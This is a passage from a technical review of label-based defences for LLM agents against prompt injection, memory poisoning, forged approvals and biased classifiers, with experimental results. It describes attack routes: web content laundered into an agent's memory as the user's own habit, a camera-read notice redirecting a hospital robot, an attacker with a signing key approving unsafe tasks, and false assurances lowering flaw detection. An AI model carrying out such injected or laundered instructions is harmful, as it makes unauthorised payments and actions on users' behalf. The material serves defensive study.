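With GPT-4o, the unprotected basic agent completed about 84 per cent of tasks, averaged over the four settings, and FIDES with its policy completed about 50 per cent. Some of this drop is intentional, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Other failures came from the model confusing variable names, and a stronger model made fewer of these mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks under the policy, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-4o. Both models date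 from 2024, so newer ones may well narrow the gap further.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) similarly reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed. Garby and colleagues' own agent, in which enforcement is always on, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its checks, and it resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs.

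### Asking people less often

Many real agents ask a person before every consequential action, so Kolluri and colleagues consider it unfair to compare these designs with an agent that acts freely. Because labels can show which of those questions are unnecessary, the researchers measured how many tasks an agent completed without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, the basic agent completed 24.3 per cent of tasks this way, the same agent with labels 35.5 per cent, and FIDES 50.1 per cent.

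Prudentia builds on FIDES by giving the planning model the labels and policies, so that it can look for a plan the policies allow. Prudentia completed 59.1 per cent of the tasks without approval. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 compared with 36.8 across all completed tasks) but completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2 per cent compared with 75.7).

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once and the agent can do all ten without asking again. Endorsement is riskier than an ordinary approval, because a user who overlooks a hidden instruction in the email has approved everything that follows from it. The experiment assumed that users would answer correctly.

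On WASP, a test of agents that browse the web, attackers diverted the basic agent in 14.6 to 61.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model and website. Prudentia stopped every attack and required no approvals. The tasks suited Prudentia because the agent only had to upvote or comment on a post and never needed to read text written by other users.

Other papers remove particular restrictions. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets an agent keep using tools, subject to the policies, after it has read untrusted data; the original two-model design gave such an agent no tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents and tests the result with five models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds rules that cover a whole run, because CaMeL's policies apply to a single moment in the run and can't naturally express a requirement that something must eventually happen, such as closing every support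 ticket the agent opens.

### The argument for out-of-band metadata

FIDES and CaMeL keep labels in the program that runs the agent. Akidau and colleagues at the data company Redpanda want to keep them in the infrastructure that connects agents to an organisation's data. They reason that an agent may mishandle labels, misread a policy in its prompt or leave an action out of its own log, so they treat the agent's whole process and the tools it calls as untrusted.

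Their out-of-band channels are closed to the agent, follow a fixed configuration, and work across different companies' systems. For example, a counter in a gateway that every trade must pass through enforces a limit of ten trades an hour. The limit applies even if the agent isn't told about it or doesn't try to comply.

Akidau and colleagues demonstrated this with agents that manage investment portfolios for several clients. When an agent asks for a client's holdings, the gateway identifies the client from the agent's credential and adds the name itself. The agent has no field for the client's name, so a manipulated model can't enter a different one. ServiceNow's faulty chat interface, by contrast, took the user's identity from an address the caller supplied.

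The demonstration also sends trades above a certain value to a person for approval. Akidau and colleagues argue that an agent can't avoid this step by misreporting the value, because the routing happens after the agent has finished. But the agent writes the estimated value that the infrastructure compares with the threshold, so their argument holds only if the infrastructure also calculates the value from the order itself.

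### AuthGuard-R: a list of permitted sources for each field

A single integrity label for a whole conversation is crude. For example, a delivery robot has to react to what its camera sees, but a sign on a wall shouldn't be able to change the robot's destination. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) addresses this by specifying which sources may set each field of a robot's instructions.

AuthGuard-R gives every value one of eight provenance labels: operator, supervisor, trusted sensor, camera, audio, retrieval, memory or model. An operator digitally signs the robot's mission before it starts. Each field *f* has a list of permitted sources, AllowedSrc(*f*), and AuthGuard-R accepts a change to *f* only if the new value's label is on that list.

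| Field | Sources that may normally change it |
|---|---|
| Destination, object to carry, permission to record, approval threshold | Operator, supervisor |
| Current position, presence of an obstacle | Trusted sensor |

In the paper's example, a hospital robot has to take medicine to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. Its camera picks up a notice saying the station is closed and deliveries should go to Station 103. The model plans a route to 103 that would pass a check for collisions or speeding. AuthGuard-R rejects the plan because the new destination has the label "camera".

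The notice may be true, but a provenance label records where a value entered the system, so an accurate notice on a wall gets the same label as a malicious one. If Station 101 is closed, the operator has to authorise a new mission, and in a hospital that delay could matter.

Chepuri and Srivastava ran 240 attack trials with two planning models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. The models followed the attacker's change in 109 trials, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 resulting actions. The researchers call these results preliminary and have not yet completed the larger tests in a robot simulator.

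### What the guarantees assume

All these designs assume that the first label is right. Under a policy that stops every correctly labelled attack, *d* in the miss-rate formula from the first section is 1, and the formula reduces to *s*, the fraction of harmful items that wrongly carry a trusted label. The model may still refuse some of those, but the policy won't stop them. (The next section covers experiments that measured the effect of corrupted labels.)

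The initial labels are often based on guesses. Costa and colleagues infer who is allowed to read an email from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. They also suggest that a system could upgrade a document to "trusted" after a prompt-injection detector has passed it. The system could then allow more tasks, but the integrity label would be only as reliable as the detector.

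Defaults matter in FIDES as much as they do in MCP. Microsoft released FIDES on 20 May 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) says that the framework treats data from unlabelled tools as trusted and public, whereas MCP's defaults treat unlabelled tools as the worst case. Microsoft lists this default among the release's limitations and has asked developers whether they would prefer a stricter one.

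The people and programs that supply labels must also be trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues state that they, like the designers of FIDES and CaMeL, assume a trustworthy user, planning model and set of tools. These designs do not defend against malicious tool descriptions. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests using MCP's existing annotations where a server supplies no labels, for example by allowing every call to a tool marked read-only and closed-world. This is convenient, but it again relies on suppliers to describe their own tools accurately.

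The component that keeps the labels must be sound as well. Garby and colleagues found two gaps in CaMeL's tracking of confidential data. It misses what a program reveals by skipping a step, and it doesn't track labels at all in the ordinary code around its interpreter. FIDES tracks the data an agent sends but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions. Someone who sees an assistant book a taxi to a hospital may learn something about a private email even though no text from the email has left the system. Costa and colleagues, who designed FIDES, left this gap because they decided that closing it would block too many legitimate actions.

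Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language in which every operation carries labels forward. They used Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, to prove that the tracking is sound for every program written in their language, including programs that a model generates at runtime. The theorems cover the interpreter that calls the model, but developers still have to assign the first labels correctly.

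### When restrictive labels spread

Joining labels can only make them stricter, so as an agent reads more, its conversation becomes less trusted and fewer people are allowed to receive what it writes. Researchers call this label creep.

A simple calculation shows how quickly it can happen. Suppose each tool result has a probability *p* of being untrusted, independently of the others. The probability that a conversation is still trusted after *n* results is:

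(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one result in ten is untrusted, only about 12 per cent of conversations are still trusted after 20 results. Reader lists shrink in a similar way. Microsoft gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in an inbox, including one from Priya and one from Marco. Once the agent has read both, only Alex may receive what it writes, so it can't reply to either of them without approval. This restriction helps keep Priya's unpublished sales figures out of a reply to Marco, but it also needlessly holds up a reply that would only confirm a lunch.

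Dividing the work among several agents slows the spread of labels, as hiding text in variables does. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated groups of agents without language models. They measured the share of tool calls that ran with, or introduced, a high-sensitivity label. The share fell as they added agents, because each agent has its own memory. It also fell when they gave all the sensitive tools to a few agents, such as one that handles all banking tasks.

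Direct connections between agents also helped, because a message that passes through an intermediary leaves its label there. But every connection needs monitoring. If each agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 have 190. Labels spread even with an ideal arrangement for each task, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to relax a label.

One way to avoid unnecessary labels is to estimate which inputs influenced a model's output and keep only their labels. *Sightline* (2026) does this for an agent running Qwen3-8B. It removed 50 per cent of the label creep, with a miss rate of 3.9 per cent of episodes, and no attack in the test got past an integrity policy. This could make label tracking far more practical, but it replaces a fixed rule with a statistical estimate. An attacker would look for cases where the estimate is wrong, so the miss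 rate in ordinary use may understate the rate under attack.

Another option is to use finer labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of a web agent that could label each passage by the site it came from, so that one untrusted site need not affect everything else. But a model mixes all the passages when it writes, which makes its output hard to label by source. The same paper suggests labels that record how much information an output carries about each source, instead of a plain yes or no.

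### Eight academic designs and no production system

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed the field as of April 2026, covering 59 papers, 26 security plugins and 21 agent systems in production use. Eight of the papers proposed trust labelling, in which users mark data sources or tool outputs with labels that later checks rely on. None of the 21 production systems offered it, but 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval of individual actions and 14 let users write policies.

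Wang and colleagues think the main obstacle is that trust labels don't match how people think about their data. Few users could say what integrity level a calendar entry should have. Their explanation is plausible, but the survey came only about a year after the FIDES and CaMeL papers, which is a short time for a research design to reach a product. The count also covers only labels that users can see and set, so it might not include a system that tracked provenance internally.

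The zero no longer describes the field, because Microsoft and GitHub now offer software of this kind.

| Software | Where the first label comes from | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework | The developer of each data source | Integrity and confidentiality, before each tool call |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | GitHub's MCP server | Integrity and confidentiality, for selected GitHub tools |
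| GitHub Agentic Workflows | The author's standing in a project and maintainers' endorsements | Integrity, before the agent sees the content |

The first two are early versions. Agent Framework is a toolkit, so it protects users only if developers build agents with the feature turned on. Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, makes the feature available through an experimental setting.

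GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents on software projects, comes closest to the survey's definition. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a ranking with code merged by maintainers at the top, followed by content from project members, outside contributors, and strangers. A project sets a minimum level, and a gateway removes content below it before the agent sees it. Maintainers can raise a single comment to the members' level with a thumbs-up or lower it with a thumbs-down, and a thumbs-down overrides a thumbs-up.

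This makes labelling much easier than Wang and colleagues feared, since maintainers already react to comments and GitHub already records who belongs to a project. It also makes the labels depend on account security. GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the system will label the attacker's comments as approved. The system also doesn't yet use confidentiality labels to block anything, so integrity filtering can't stop an agent from copying private code into a public project.

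## Two experiments in which the labels themselves were corrupted

FIDES, CaMeL and similar designs enforce labels outside the model but assume the first label is correct. Two experiments from 2026 tested what happens when it isn't. In July, Xu, Xiao and colleagues deleted and falsified the labels on an agent's stored memories (*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*). In September, Safin, Zisad and colleagues gave an attacker the secret key that a group of agents used to sign approvals (*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*).

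### How a memory loses its origin

Many agents have a long-term memory so that they can use information from one session in a later one. Often, a model writes short notes to store in place of whole conversations, a step called consolidation. The agent retrieves the relevant notes when a new task begins.

Suppose an agent reads a web page that recommends paying a certain supplier through a particular website. The agent might save a note that the user pays the supplier this way, without mentioning the web page. A month later, the user asks the agent to pay the supplier, and the agent retrieves the note. Its wording is harmless, and with the source missing, it looks like a record of the user's own habits. Xu and colleagues call this memory provenance laundering.

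One experiment tested six small open-weight models in scenarios based on AgentDojo. The models' notes presented outside content as the user's history, workflow or confirmation in 96 to 100 per cent of cases, but the agent then carried out the harmful action in only 5 to 49 per cent. The false note stays in memory for later tasks even when the agent doesn't act on it, so a low rate of successful attacks doesn't mean that the memory is sound.

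Newer models make the same mistake less often. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from existing products. They built 350 pairs of histories that differed only in whether the user or a source without the user's authority had made a statement. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, at least some notes gave the unauthorised statement too much authority. The average rate was 17.8 per cent, but it was that low mainly because the notes left the statement out 74 per cent of the time. About two-thirds of the notes that included the statement gave it too much authority.

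The record of where text came from can also be lost within a single session. When a conversation gets too long for the model, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a model-written summary, a step called compaction. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the software inserted the summary as a user message. That role tag was wrong, because a model had written the text, partly from documents and tool results.

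### The non-amplification rule

Xu and colleagues propose that storing, summarising or rewording a piece of text must never increase its authority. Under this rule, called non-amplification, each claim in a memory has at most the authority of the least trusted source that supports it:

authority of a claim ≤ min(authority of each supporting source)

The levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. FIDES combines integrity labels in the same way, but within one session, whereas here the label must last until the agent uses the memory, perhaps weeks later. Only an event that the platform itself records, such as the user clicking a confirmation button, can raise the level. The event must concern the same user, target and kind of action.

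Louck (2026) had published a similar rule in June in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*. The rule sets a memory's authority when the agent writes the memory, based on the channel the information came through. That authority can rise later if the user approves the specific action or if two independent trusted sources support the information.

Xu and colleagues built their rule into a program called the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall, or PPMF. It keeps the labels in separate fields that the memory-writing model can't change. Before the agent acts, PPMF finds the memories behind the action by matching details such as an account number or web address. It then compares the lowest trust level among those memories with the level the action requires.

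| Action | Minimum trust level |
|---|---|
| Search or read | External |
| Open a saved workflow or an account page | User history |
| Send, delete, buy or change a password | User-confirmed |

The note about the supplier came from a web page, so its level is external, and PPMF would block the payment until the user confirmed it. If PPMF can't identify which memory supports an action, it uses the lowest level among all the memories the agent retrieved, so a genuine confirmation of another purchase can't authorise this one.

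### Results with intact labels

For their main robustness tests, Xu and colleagues converted records of 726 AgentDojo runs into two-stage scenarios. In 629 of them, outside content from the first task led to an unauthorised action in the second. In the other 97, the action was legitimate and the user had confirmed it.

Every attack succeeded when the agent had no defence. A filter that searched the notes for suspicious terms let 51.8 per cent of attacks through and blocked 22.7 per cent of the legitimate actions. PPMF stopped all 629 attacks and allowed all 97 legitimate actions. As in the FIDES tests, no attack arrived under a trusted label, so blocking every attack shows only that the software applied its rule correctly to simulated tasks.

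The experiment also shows why the label has to be separate from the text. When the notes named their sources in words but nothing enforced those attributions, attacks succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of a smaller set of invented cases. Zhan and colleagues found that naming the source in the note modestly reduced unauthorised actions, from 50.3 to 40.5 per cent. A separate authority label reduced them to 5.8 per cent, and using both to 2.7 per cent.

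Zhan and colleagues then tested a complete system in which a model worked out which message each note came from, and ordinary code turned its answer into a label. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9 per cent to zero, while the success rate on legitimate tasks barely changed (39.7 per cent before, 40.0 after). The model gave too much authority to about 0.6 per cent of 4,453 notes. None of these errors led to an unauthorised action in the test, but an attacker would try to cause more of them.

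### Missing labels and false labels

Xu and colleagues next corrupted a share of the labels in the 726 scenarios.

| Corruption | Successful attacks | Legitimate actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Source missing in 10% | 0% | 88.7% |
| Source missing in 20% | 0% | 81.4% |
| Confirmation missing in 20% | 0% | 78.4% |
| Source, confirmation and risk each missing in 10% | 0% | 82.5% |
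| Source changed to "user history" in 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Confirmation falsified in 10% | 8.8% | 100% |
| Risk lowered to "read-only" in 10% | 11.2% | 100% |

Missing labels let no attacks through because PPMF treats a missing source as unknown, a missing confirmation as no confirmation, and a missing risk label as the highest risk. However, it also refuses more legitimate actions, roughly in proportion to the share of labels missing. The test had only 97 legitimate scenarios, so the increase with 10 per cent of labels missing amounts to about 11 refused actions.

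In 50 other cases with missing support, PPMF refused the first attempt but allowed the action after the user confirmed it once. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether people would tire of confirming. Louck tested a stricter version of an existing defence, which refused every action of unclear provenance. Attacks that worked through the agent's own summaries fell from 78 per cent to zero. The defence also blocked every legitimate action whose provenance was unclear, so it can stop a lot of legitimate work when provenance is often unclear.

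A company can reduce this problem by having its software write each memory and its label together, so that neither exists without the other. The agent also has to retrieve the right memory. When Xu and colleagues added 20 irrelevant memories to each scenario and let the agent retrieve only ten memories, 79.4 per cent of legitimate actions succeeded, because the agent often missed the memory containing the confirmation. Retrieving 20 raised this to 99.0 per cent.

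By contrast, false labels blocked no legitimate actions, but the share of attacks that succeeded was close to the share of labels falsified, as the miss-rate formula in the first section predicts. About 10 per cent of harmful actions carried a label that PPMF accepted, and those actions went through no other check.

The experiment falsified a fixed share of the labels, whereas a real attacker might forge a confirmation for every attack. The 9 to 11 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the risk in real products.

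Changing only the source label had no effect because of the policy's thresholds. A high-risk action requires a user-confirmed memory, and "user history" is one level lower, so a web page relabelled as user history still couldn't authorise a payment. It could have authorised opening a saved workflow, which requires only user history, but the attacks in this test aimed at riskier actions. Source labels therefore still need protection.

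Xu and colleagues assume that an attacker can write web pages, emails and other outside content but can't alter the platform's own records, so their threat model excludes falsified labels. PPMF needs this assumption because it relies only on those records and can't distinguish a forged confirmation from a real one. They also exclude attackers who trick a real user into confirming.

This is a reasonable way to state a guarantee, but a company that adopts PPMF still has to protect the labels by other means. Google's agent toolkit accepted forged confirmations until July 2026, so the assumption can fail in widely available software. Xu and colleagues recommend logs that programs can add to but not edit, signed records of each confirmation, and regular audits of the risk labels.

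### False permissions without an attacker

A memory can also contain a false permission that nobody forged. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) describes a manager who lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from one caterer, up to $6,000. The manager later limits the permission to lunches. An accounting record then lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments", and the model adds refreshments to the stored permission. When someone requests $6,000 of refreshments, the agent finds that permission and places the order.

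Cerruti and colleagues tested seven memory-writing models on invented cases in procurement, cybersecurity and finance. In the worst condition, the stored memory wrongly permitted 45.4 per cent of unauthorised requests. When a memory contained a false permission, the agent acted on it in 99.0 per cent of trials. When the researchers replaced the memory with a correct one, the agent acted in only 1 of 390 trials, so the memory was the cause.

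An origin check like PPMF's can miss this kind of error. The manager did grant a permission, so the source label may be correct even though the record of what the manager permitted is wrong. Cerruti and colleagues tried keeping only permissions whose cited sources all had the authority to grant them. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5 to 7.3 per cent, but legitimate actions fell from 93.1 to 53.2 per cent because the filter deleted valid permissions whose records also cited a colleague.

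Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three blocks of messages worked better. It reduced unauthorised actions from an average of 27.7 to 4.3 per cent without reducing legitimate ones, although the model had to read up to three times as much text. Timing affected the benefit in a small procurement test, where the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5 per cent when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, and 48.1 per cent when two ordinary updates followed it.

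### A reviewer that signs false approvals

Safin and colleagues studied approvals passed between agents in a system with four roles. The Supervisor is an ordinary program that passes each task to the others in a fixed order. The Researcher retrieves and summarises information, the Validator reviews the task, and the Executor carries out the action on a test database of 1,000 email headers. The Researcher and Validator use Gemma 4, an open-weight model.

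The researchers wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran them under three conditions:

- **Baseline:** the sources and agents are honest.
- **Memory poisoning:** a compromised routine replaces the Validator, approves every task and signs the approval.
- **Agent hijacking:** the Researcher retrieves a document that falsely presents the task as already approved.

Before it acts, the Executor requires a signed token and consults a separate policy. The token works only once and covers one task and the data that task may use. The policy takes as input the proposed action and the data involved, but never the retrieved documents or the Validator's verdict.

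Safin and colleagues repeated the memory-poisoning attack with the checks switched on and off to measure what each check contributed. The attacker had the signing key throughout.

| Checks in use | Unsafe tasks carried out |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100% |
| Signed token only | 100% |
| Separate policy only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

The policy provided all the protection in this test. Each row comes from a single run of the 60 tasks, but the result for the token follows from the design, since an attacker with the key can sign anything. The token should still stop an attacker without the key from forging or reusing approvals, but Safin and colleagues did not test that case.

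The policy's perfect score should be treated with more caution because, in the main version, the policy copied the labels that the researchers used to grade the tasks, so it couldn't make a mistake. The researchers then wrote a separate list of permitted actions and data without using those labels. This list agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks and stopped every unsafe action. But the same group wrote both the tasks and the list, and a real company's policy would contain errors. It would also have to cover actions that can't be judged from a short list. For example, a refund may be right for one customer and wrong for another, even though both cases involve the same kind of action and data.

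Agent hijacking got no unsafe tasks through, even without the two checks, because the false approval was so conspicuous that the Validator treated it as a warning sign. But the Validator also treated legitimate tasks as suspect, and blocked 49.1 per cent of them with both checks on. Safin and colleagues added an Observer, another call to the same model, to remove false claims of approval before the Validator read the summary. This reduced the share of legitimate tasks blocked to 7.4 per cent. The Validator now approved 4.2 per cent of the unsafe tasks, about 3 of 72, but the later checks stopped them all. A subtler document might have misled the Validator more often.

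### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with the key issued a label and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the label is true. In Safin and colleagues' words, "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". The false approvals in their experiment had valid signatures.

Their token uses a message authentication code, which the issuer and the checker compute with the same secret key, so a valid code can't show which of them produced it. A signature made with a private key and checked with a public key removes this doubt, but the issuer can still sign a false statement.

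A signature also doesn't show that a label is current or that the record is complete. Fei and colleagues built a check that adds a code to each user message on arrival. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice and then cancels, but the cancellation goes missing, the original request still has a valid code. So does an old request that reappears later.

Fei and colleagues therefore number the messages and add a code to the complete ordered list. In all 76 test transcripts, their check accepted a record with a missing message when the message count was left out, but rejected every such record and granted no permissions when the count was included. Verification took less than half a millisecond per request.

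### When the issuer is compromised

Replacing a key that an attacker has obtained prevents new forgeries only if the attacker no longer controls the issuer. The company also has to find the labels signed while the attacker had the key, because the true and false ones both have valid signatures.

One defence is to require several trusted sources to support a payment or other action. Louck tested this with three models by letting an attacker control some of the sources. When the system required two sources, no attacks succeeded if the attacker controlled one, but 67 per cent succeeded if the attacker controlled two independent ones. Requiring three sources reduced the success rate of attacks with two compromised sources to zero.

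The sources also have to be independent. When two compromised sources belonged to the same organisation or drew on the same upstream data, counting them separately let 67 per cent of attacks succeed. Louck's system counted them as one and stopped every attack. In practice, a company may not know that two of its suppliers rely on the same database. Louck suggests requiring two sources for routine actions that the company can reverse, and more for large payments or changes to permissions.

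### Checks that do not share an input

Adding checks helps much less if they all rely on the same label. Suppose two checks each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, only 1 per cent of harmful actions get past both. But if both accept any action marked "approved", an attacker who can forge that mark gets past both every time, and would get past a third check of the same kind too.

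In Safin and colleagues' system, the Validator supplies both the review and the signed token, so both fail when it is compromised. The policy still works because it examines the action itself, but it depends on an accurate description of the data the action would use. The experiment didn't test a false description. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with falsified risk labels, PPMF let attacks through when dangerous actions were labeled read-only, which suggests that a false description could also get an attack past the policy. A policy should therefore take details about the data from the tool call itself wherever possible, rather than from an earlier stage's description.

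Fei and colleagues apply the same idea to compaction. The agent reads the summary to continue its work, but the program that grants permissions reads only the user's messages. In one test, the user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked about a notice that contained a different one. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When a model derived the permissions from the summary, they allowed payment to the account in the notice in 91 per cent of cases with one model and 59 per cent with another. Permissions derived from the user's messages never allowed that payment.

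OpenAI made a related change to Codex on 15 October 2026. The agent that reviews Codex's actions now treats a compaction summary as the assistant's words, not the user's. Fei and colleagues built their own version of this rule and found that it worked as well as their signed messages while the records stayed inside one program. When the records passed through a file that the agent could write to, their version accepted old messages that an attacker had copied back in, but the signed list rejected them.

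A check that relies only on the user's words can't verify the account number if the user asks the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives, because the request doesn't contain one. Fei and colleagues prove that a check that reads only text can't distinguish a genuine notice from a forged one written in exactly the same form. The company would have to authenticate the notice's sender or confirm the account number with the landlord directly.

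## Checking a label against the content it describes

A cross-check compares a label with the content it describes, or with independent evidence about that content. Many labels describe the text itself, so a program can check them by reading it. For example, if a file marked "Public" lists 400 salaries, a program can read the file and discover that the label is wrong. A program can't check who sent a notice just by reading it.

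### Labels that content can and cannot test

| Label | Can the content test it? | Evidence to use |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Often | Card numbers, salaries, a classifier's reading of the text |
| Topic | Usually | The text |
| "Contains no instructions" | Partly | An injection detector |
| Author or source | No | The receiving server's record, a signature |
| Approval | No | The platform's record of the person's decision |
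| Identity of the user | No | The login |

It is easier to disprove a label by checking the content than to confirm it. If a file labelled "Public" contains someone's salary, the label is wrong, but a file with no recognisable sensitive data may still be a secret plan. Similarly, finding an instruction hidden in a web page disproves the label "contains no instructions", but finding none may only mean that the detector missed one.

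Labels for authorship, approval or identity depend on events outside the text, so checking them requires a record of the event or a cryptographic proof. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a paper on agents' stored memories, treats a trust label as a record of the channel a memory arrived through, so an accurate memory can still be correctly labeled "untrusted". Software can check whether whoever set the label had the authority to do so. In that paper's design, a caller can't give a memory a higher trust level than the caller has.

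*Prompt Fencing* (2025) proposes signing each passage of a prompt together with its type and trust rating, and optionally its source. If any signature fails, the system rejects the whole prompt. As with signed approvals, a label can be wrong even if its signature is valid.

### Acting on a disagreement

A cross-check on content has four steps:

1. Remove the label from the item, including any copy in the text. Some sensitivity labels print a header, footer or watermark in the document.
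2. Give the classifier the content and the list of possible labels, and record its answer.
3. Compare the answer with the existing label in ordinary code.
4. If they differ, apply a rule chosen in advance.

The simplest rule is to take the stricter of the two verdicts. It needs no staff, and a classifier's mistake can never loosen a restriction. But every false alarm blocks a harmless item, and the rule works only for labels that can be ranked by strictness, such as "Public" and "Confidential". Neither "Finance" nor "Personnel" is stricter than the other, so a person has to decide between them. Quarantine suits items that can wait and could do serious harm, such as an email attachment that appears to contain instructions for the model.

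| Existing label | Classifier's answer | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Confidential | Treat as Confidential |
| Confidential | Public | Keep Confidential, and let the owner request a change |
| Finance | Personnel | Ask the owner |
| No instructions | Contains instructions | Quarantine |

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate a computer. The system separates the parts of a web page that belong to the site's operator, which it trusts, from material that users uploaded, which it does not. If a trusted row contains text of at least four characters that also appears in an untrusted row, the system treats both as untrusted. This could produce false alarms. For example, if a user's post contained the word "Settings", the system might treat the site's real Settings button as untrusted.

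Microsoft's automatic labelling follows a mixed rule. According to Microsoft, an automatic label replaces a lower-ranked label that software applied, but never a higher-ranked one. By default it doesn't replace a label that a person chose, even a lower one. This respects authors who know more than the classifier, but it also means that a payroll file stays "Public" if an employee marked it that way by mistake. Administrators can change the setting in a labelling policy so that the higher label wins. (The control for unlabelled files that Windows Forum describes has no existing label to compare, so it relies on the classification alone.)

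### Why the classifier should not see the label

A label that means "skip the check" is an assurance that the content is safe. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) measured how such assurances affect language models that look for security flaws in code. They gave models functions with a known flaw and notes from an analysis program. Some notes were true, and others falsely stated that the missing safety check was present. The model deepseek-chat found 75 per cent of the flaws with true notes and 64 per cent with false ones. In a later test of seven more models, false notes significantly reduced detection in four, by 13 to 19 percentage points.

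False alarms had a different effect. When notes on a repaired function falsely stated that a check was missing, accuracy never fell significantly, and deepseek-chat's rose from 67 to 79 per cent. The model tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it, whereas an assurance gave it no reason to look. It disputed 80 per cent of the false alarms but only 28 per cent of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, however, it refuted 79 per cent of the false alarms and 76 per cent of the false assurances, so it could usually detect a false assurance if it checked.

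Telling the model to be sceptical isn't a reliable remedy. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64 to 82 per cent on the first set of functions, but only from 38 to 45 per cent on a new set, which could be chance. Having the model give a verdict before it saw the notes and then reconsider raised detection by about 5 points. These results are a good reason to compare the model's answer with the label in ordinary code rather than ask the model to reconcile them.

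Verifying each claim in a separate call worked better. Then telling deepseek-chat which claims the code contradicted raised its detection rate under false assurances from 54 to 66 per cent, in a test that Liu and Gao had specified in advance. A second model's rate rose from 78 to 84 per cent, but this increase was not statistically significant.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models the same code with different descriptions. On their summary measure, a statement about an earlier verdict shifted results by an average of 23.5 per cent, and a statement about the author's reputation by 18.4 per cent. When the prompt described C and C++ code as already marked "vulnerable" instead of "safe", the share of real flaws detected was 41 percentage points higher for Llama 3.3 and 28 points higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 9 points lower for GPT 5.2.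 Because the direction varies between models, a company can't correct for the bias with one fixed adjustment.

The labels also didn't make the models better at telling flawed code from sound code. Detections and false alarms rose and fell together by similar amounts, so the labels mainly changed how readily a model reported a flaw.

A model may also favour work that is labelled as its own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models rate sets of story ideas on a seven-point scale. The same set scored about 0.43 points higher when labelled "your own selection" than when labelled "another language model", and the true author made no significant difference. If one model both writes and checks labels, it therefore seems sensible to also hide who wrote them. Chae and colleagues caution that researchers still need to test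 whether hiding authorship reliably removes the bias in other settings.

A model's explanations are unlikely to reveal that a label influenced its choice. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six older models to choose between two answers with invented source labels. The models generally preferred answers labelled as human to those labelled as coming from a language model, and both to answers labelled as unknown. In one comparison, GPT-4o chose an answer 18 percentage points more often when it was labelled "expert" and the other "unknown" than when the labels were swapped. GPT-4o never mentioned the label in its explanations, and no model mentioned a human or machine source in more than 2 per cent of explanations.

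In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), attributing a statement to a person or a language model changed agreement scores by less than 1 per cent. None of these five experiments tested a classifier for document sensitivity or prompt injection, so a company should measure how labels affect its own classifier, for example by running the same items with the correct label, a false label and no label, and comparing the verdicts.

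A drawback of hiding the label is that the classifier will flag the security team's imitation phishing messages. The comparison step can resolve this by looking up each message in the team's records, without showing the label to the classifier.

### What a second check catches and costs

In the first section's example, the system missed 69 of 1,000 harmful items, 20 of them because they carried a skip label. If a second check examined the skipped items and caught 80 per cent of the harmful ones, or 16 of the 20, total misses would fall to 53.

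Suppose a million harmless items also arrive, and 600,000 of them carry the skip label. If the second check wrongly flags 1 per cent of those 600,000, it raises 6,000 false alarms to catch 16 harmful items, or 375 for each one caught. If a person spends two minutes on each false alarm, reviewing them all takes 200 hours.

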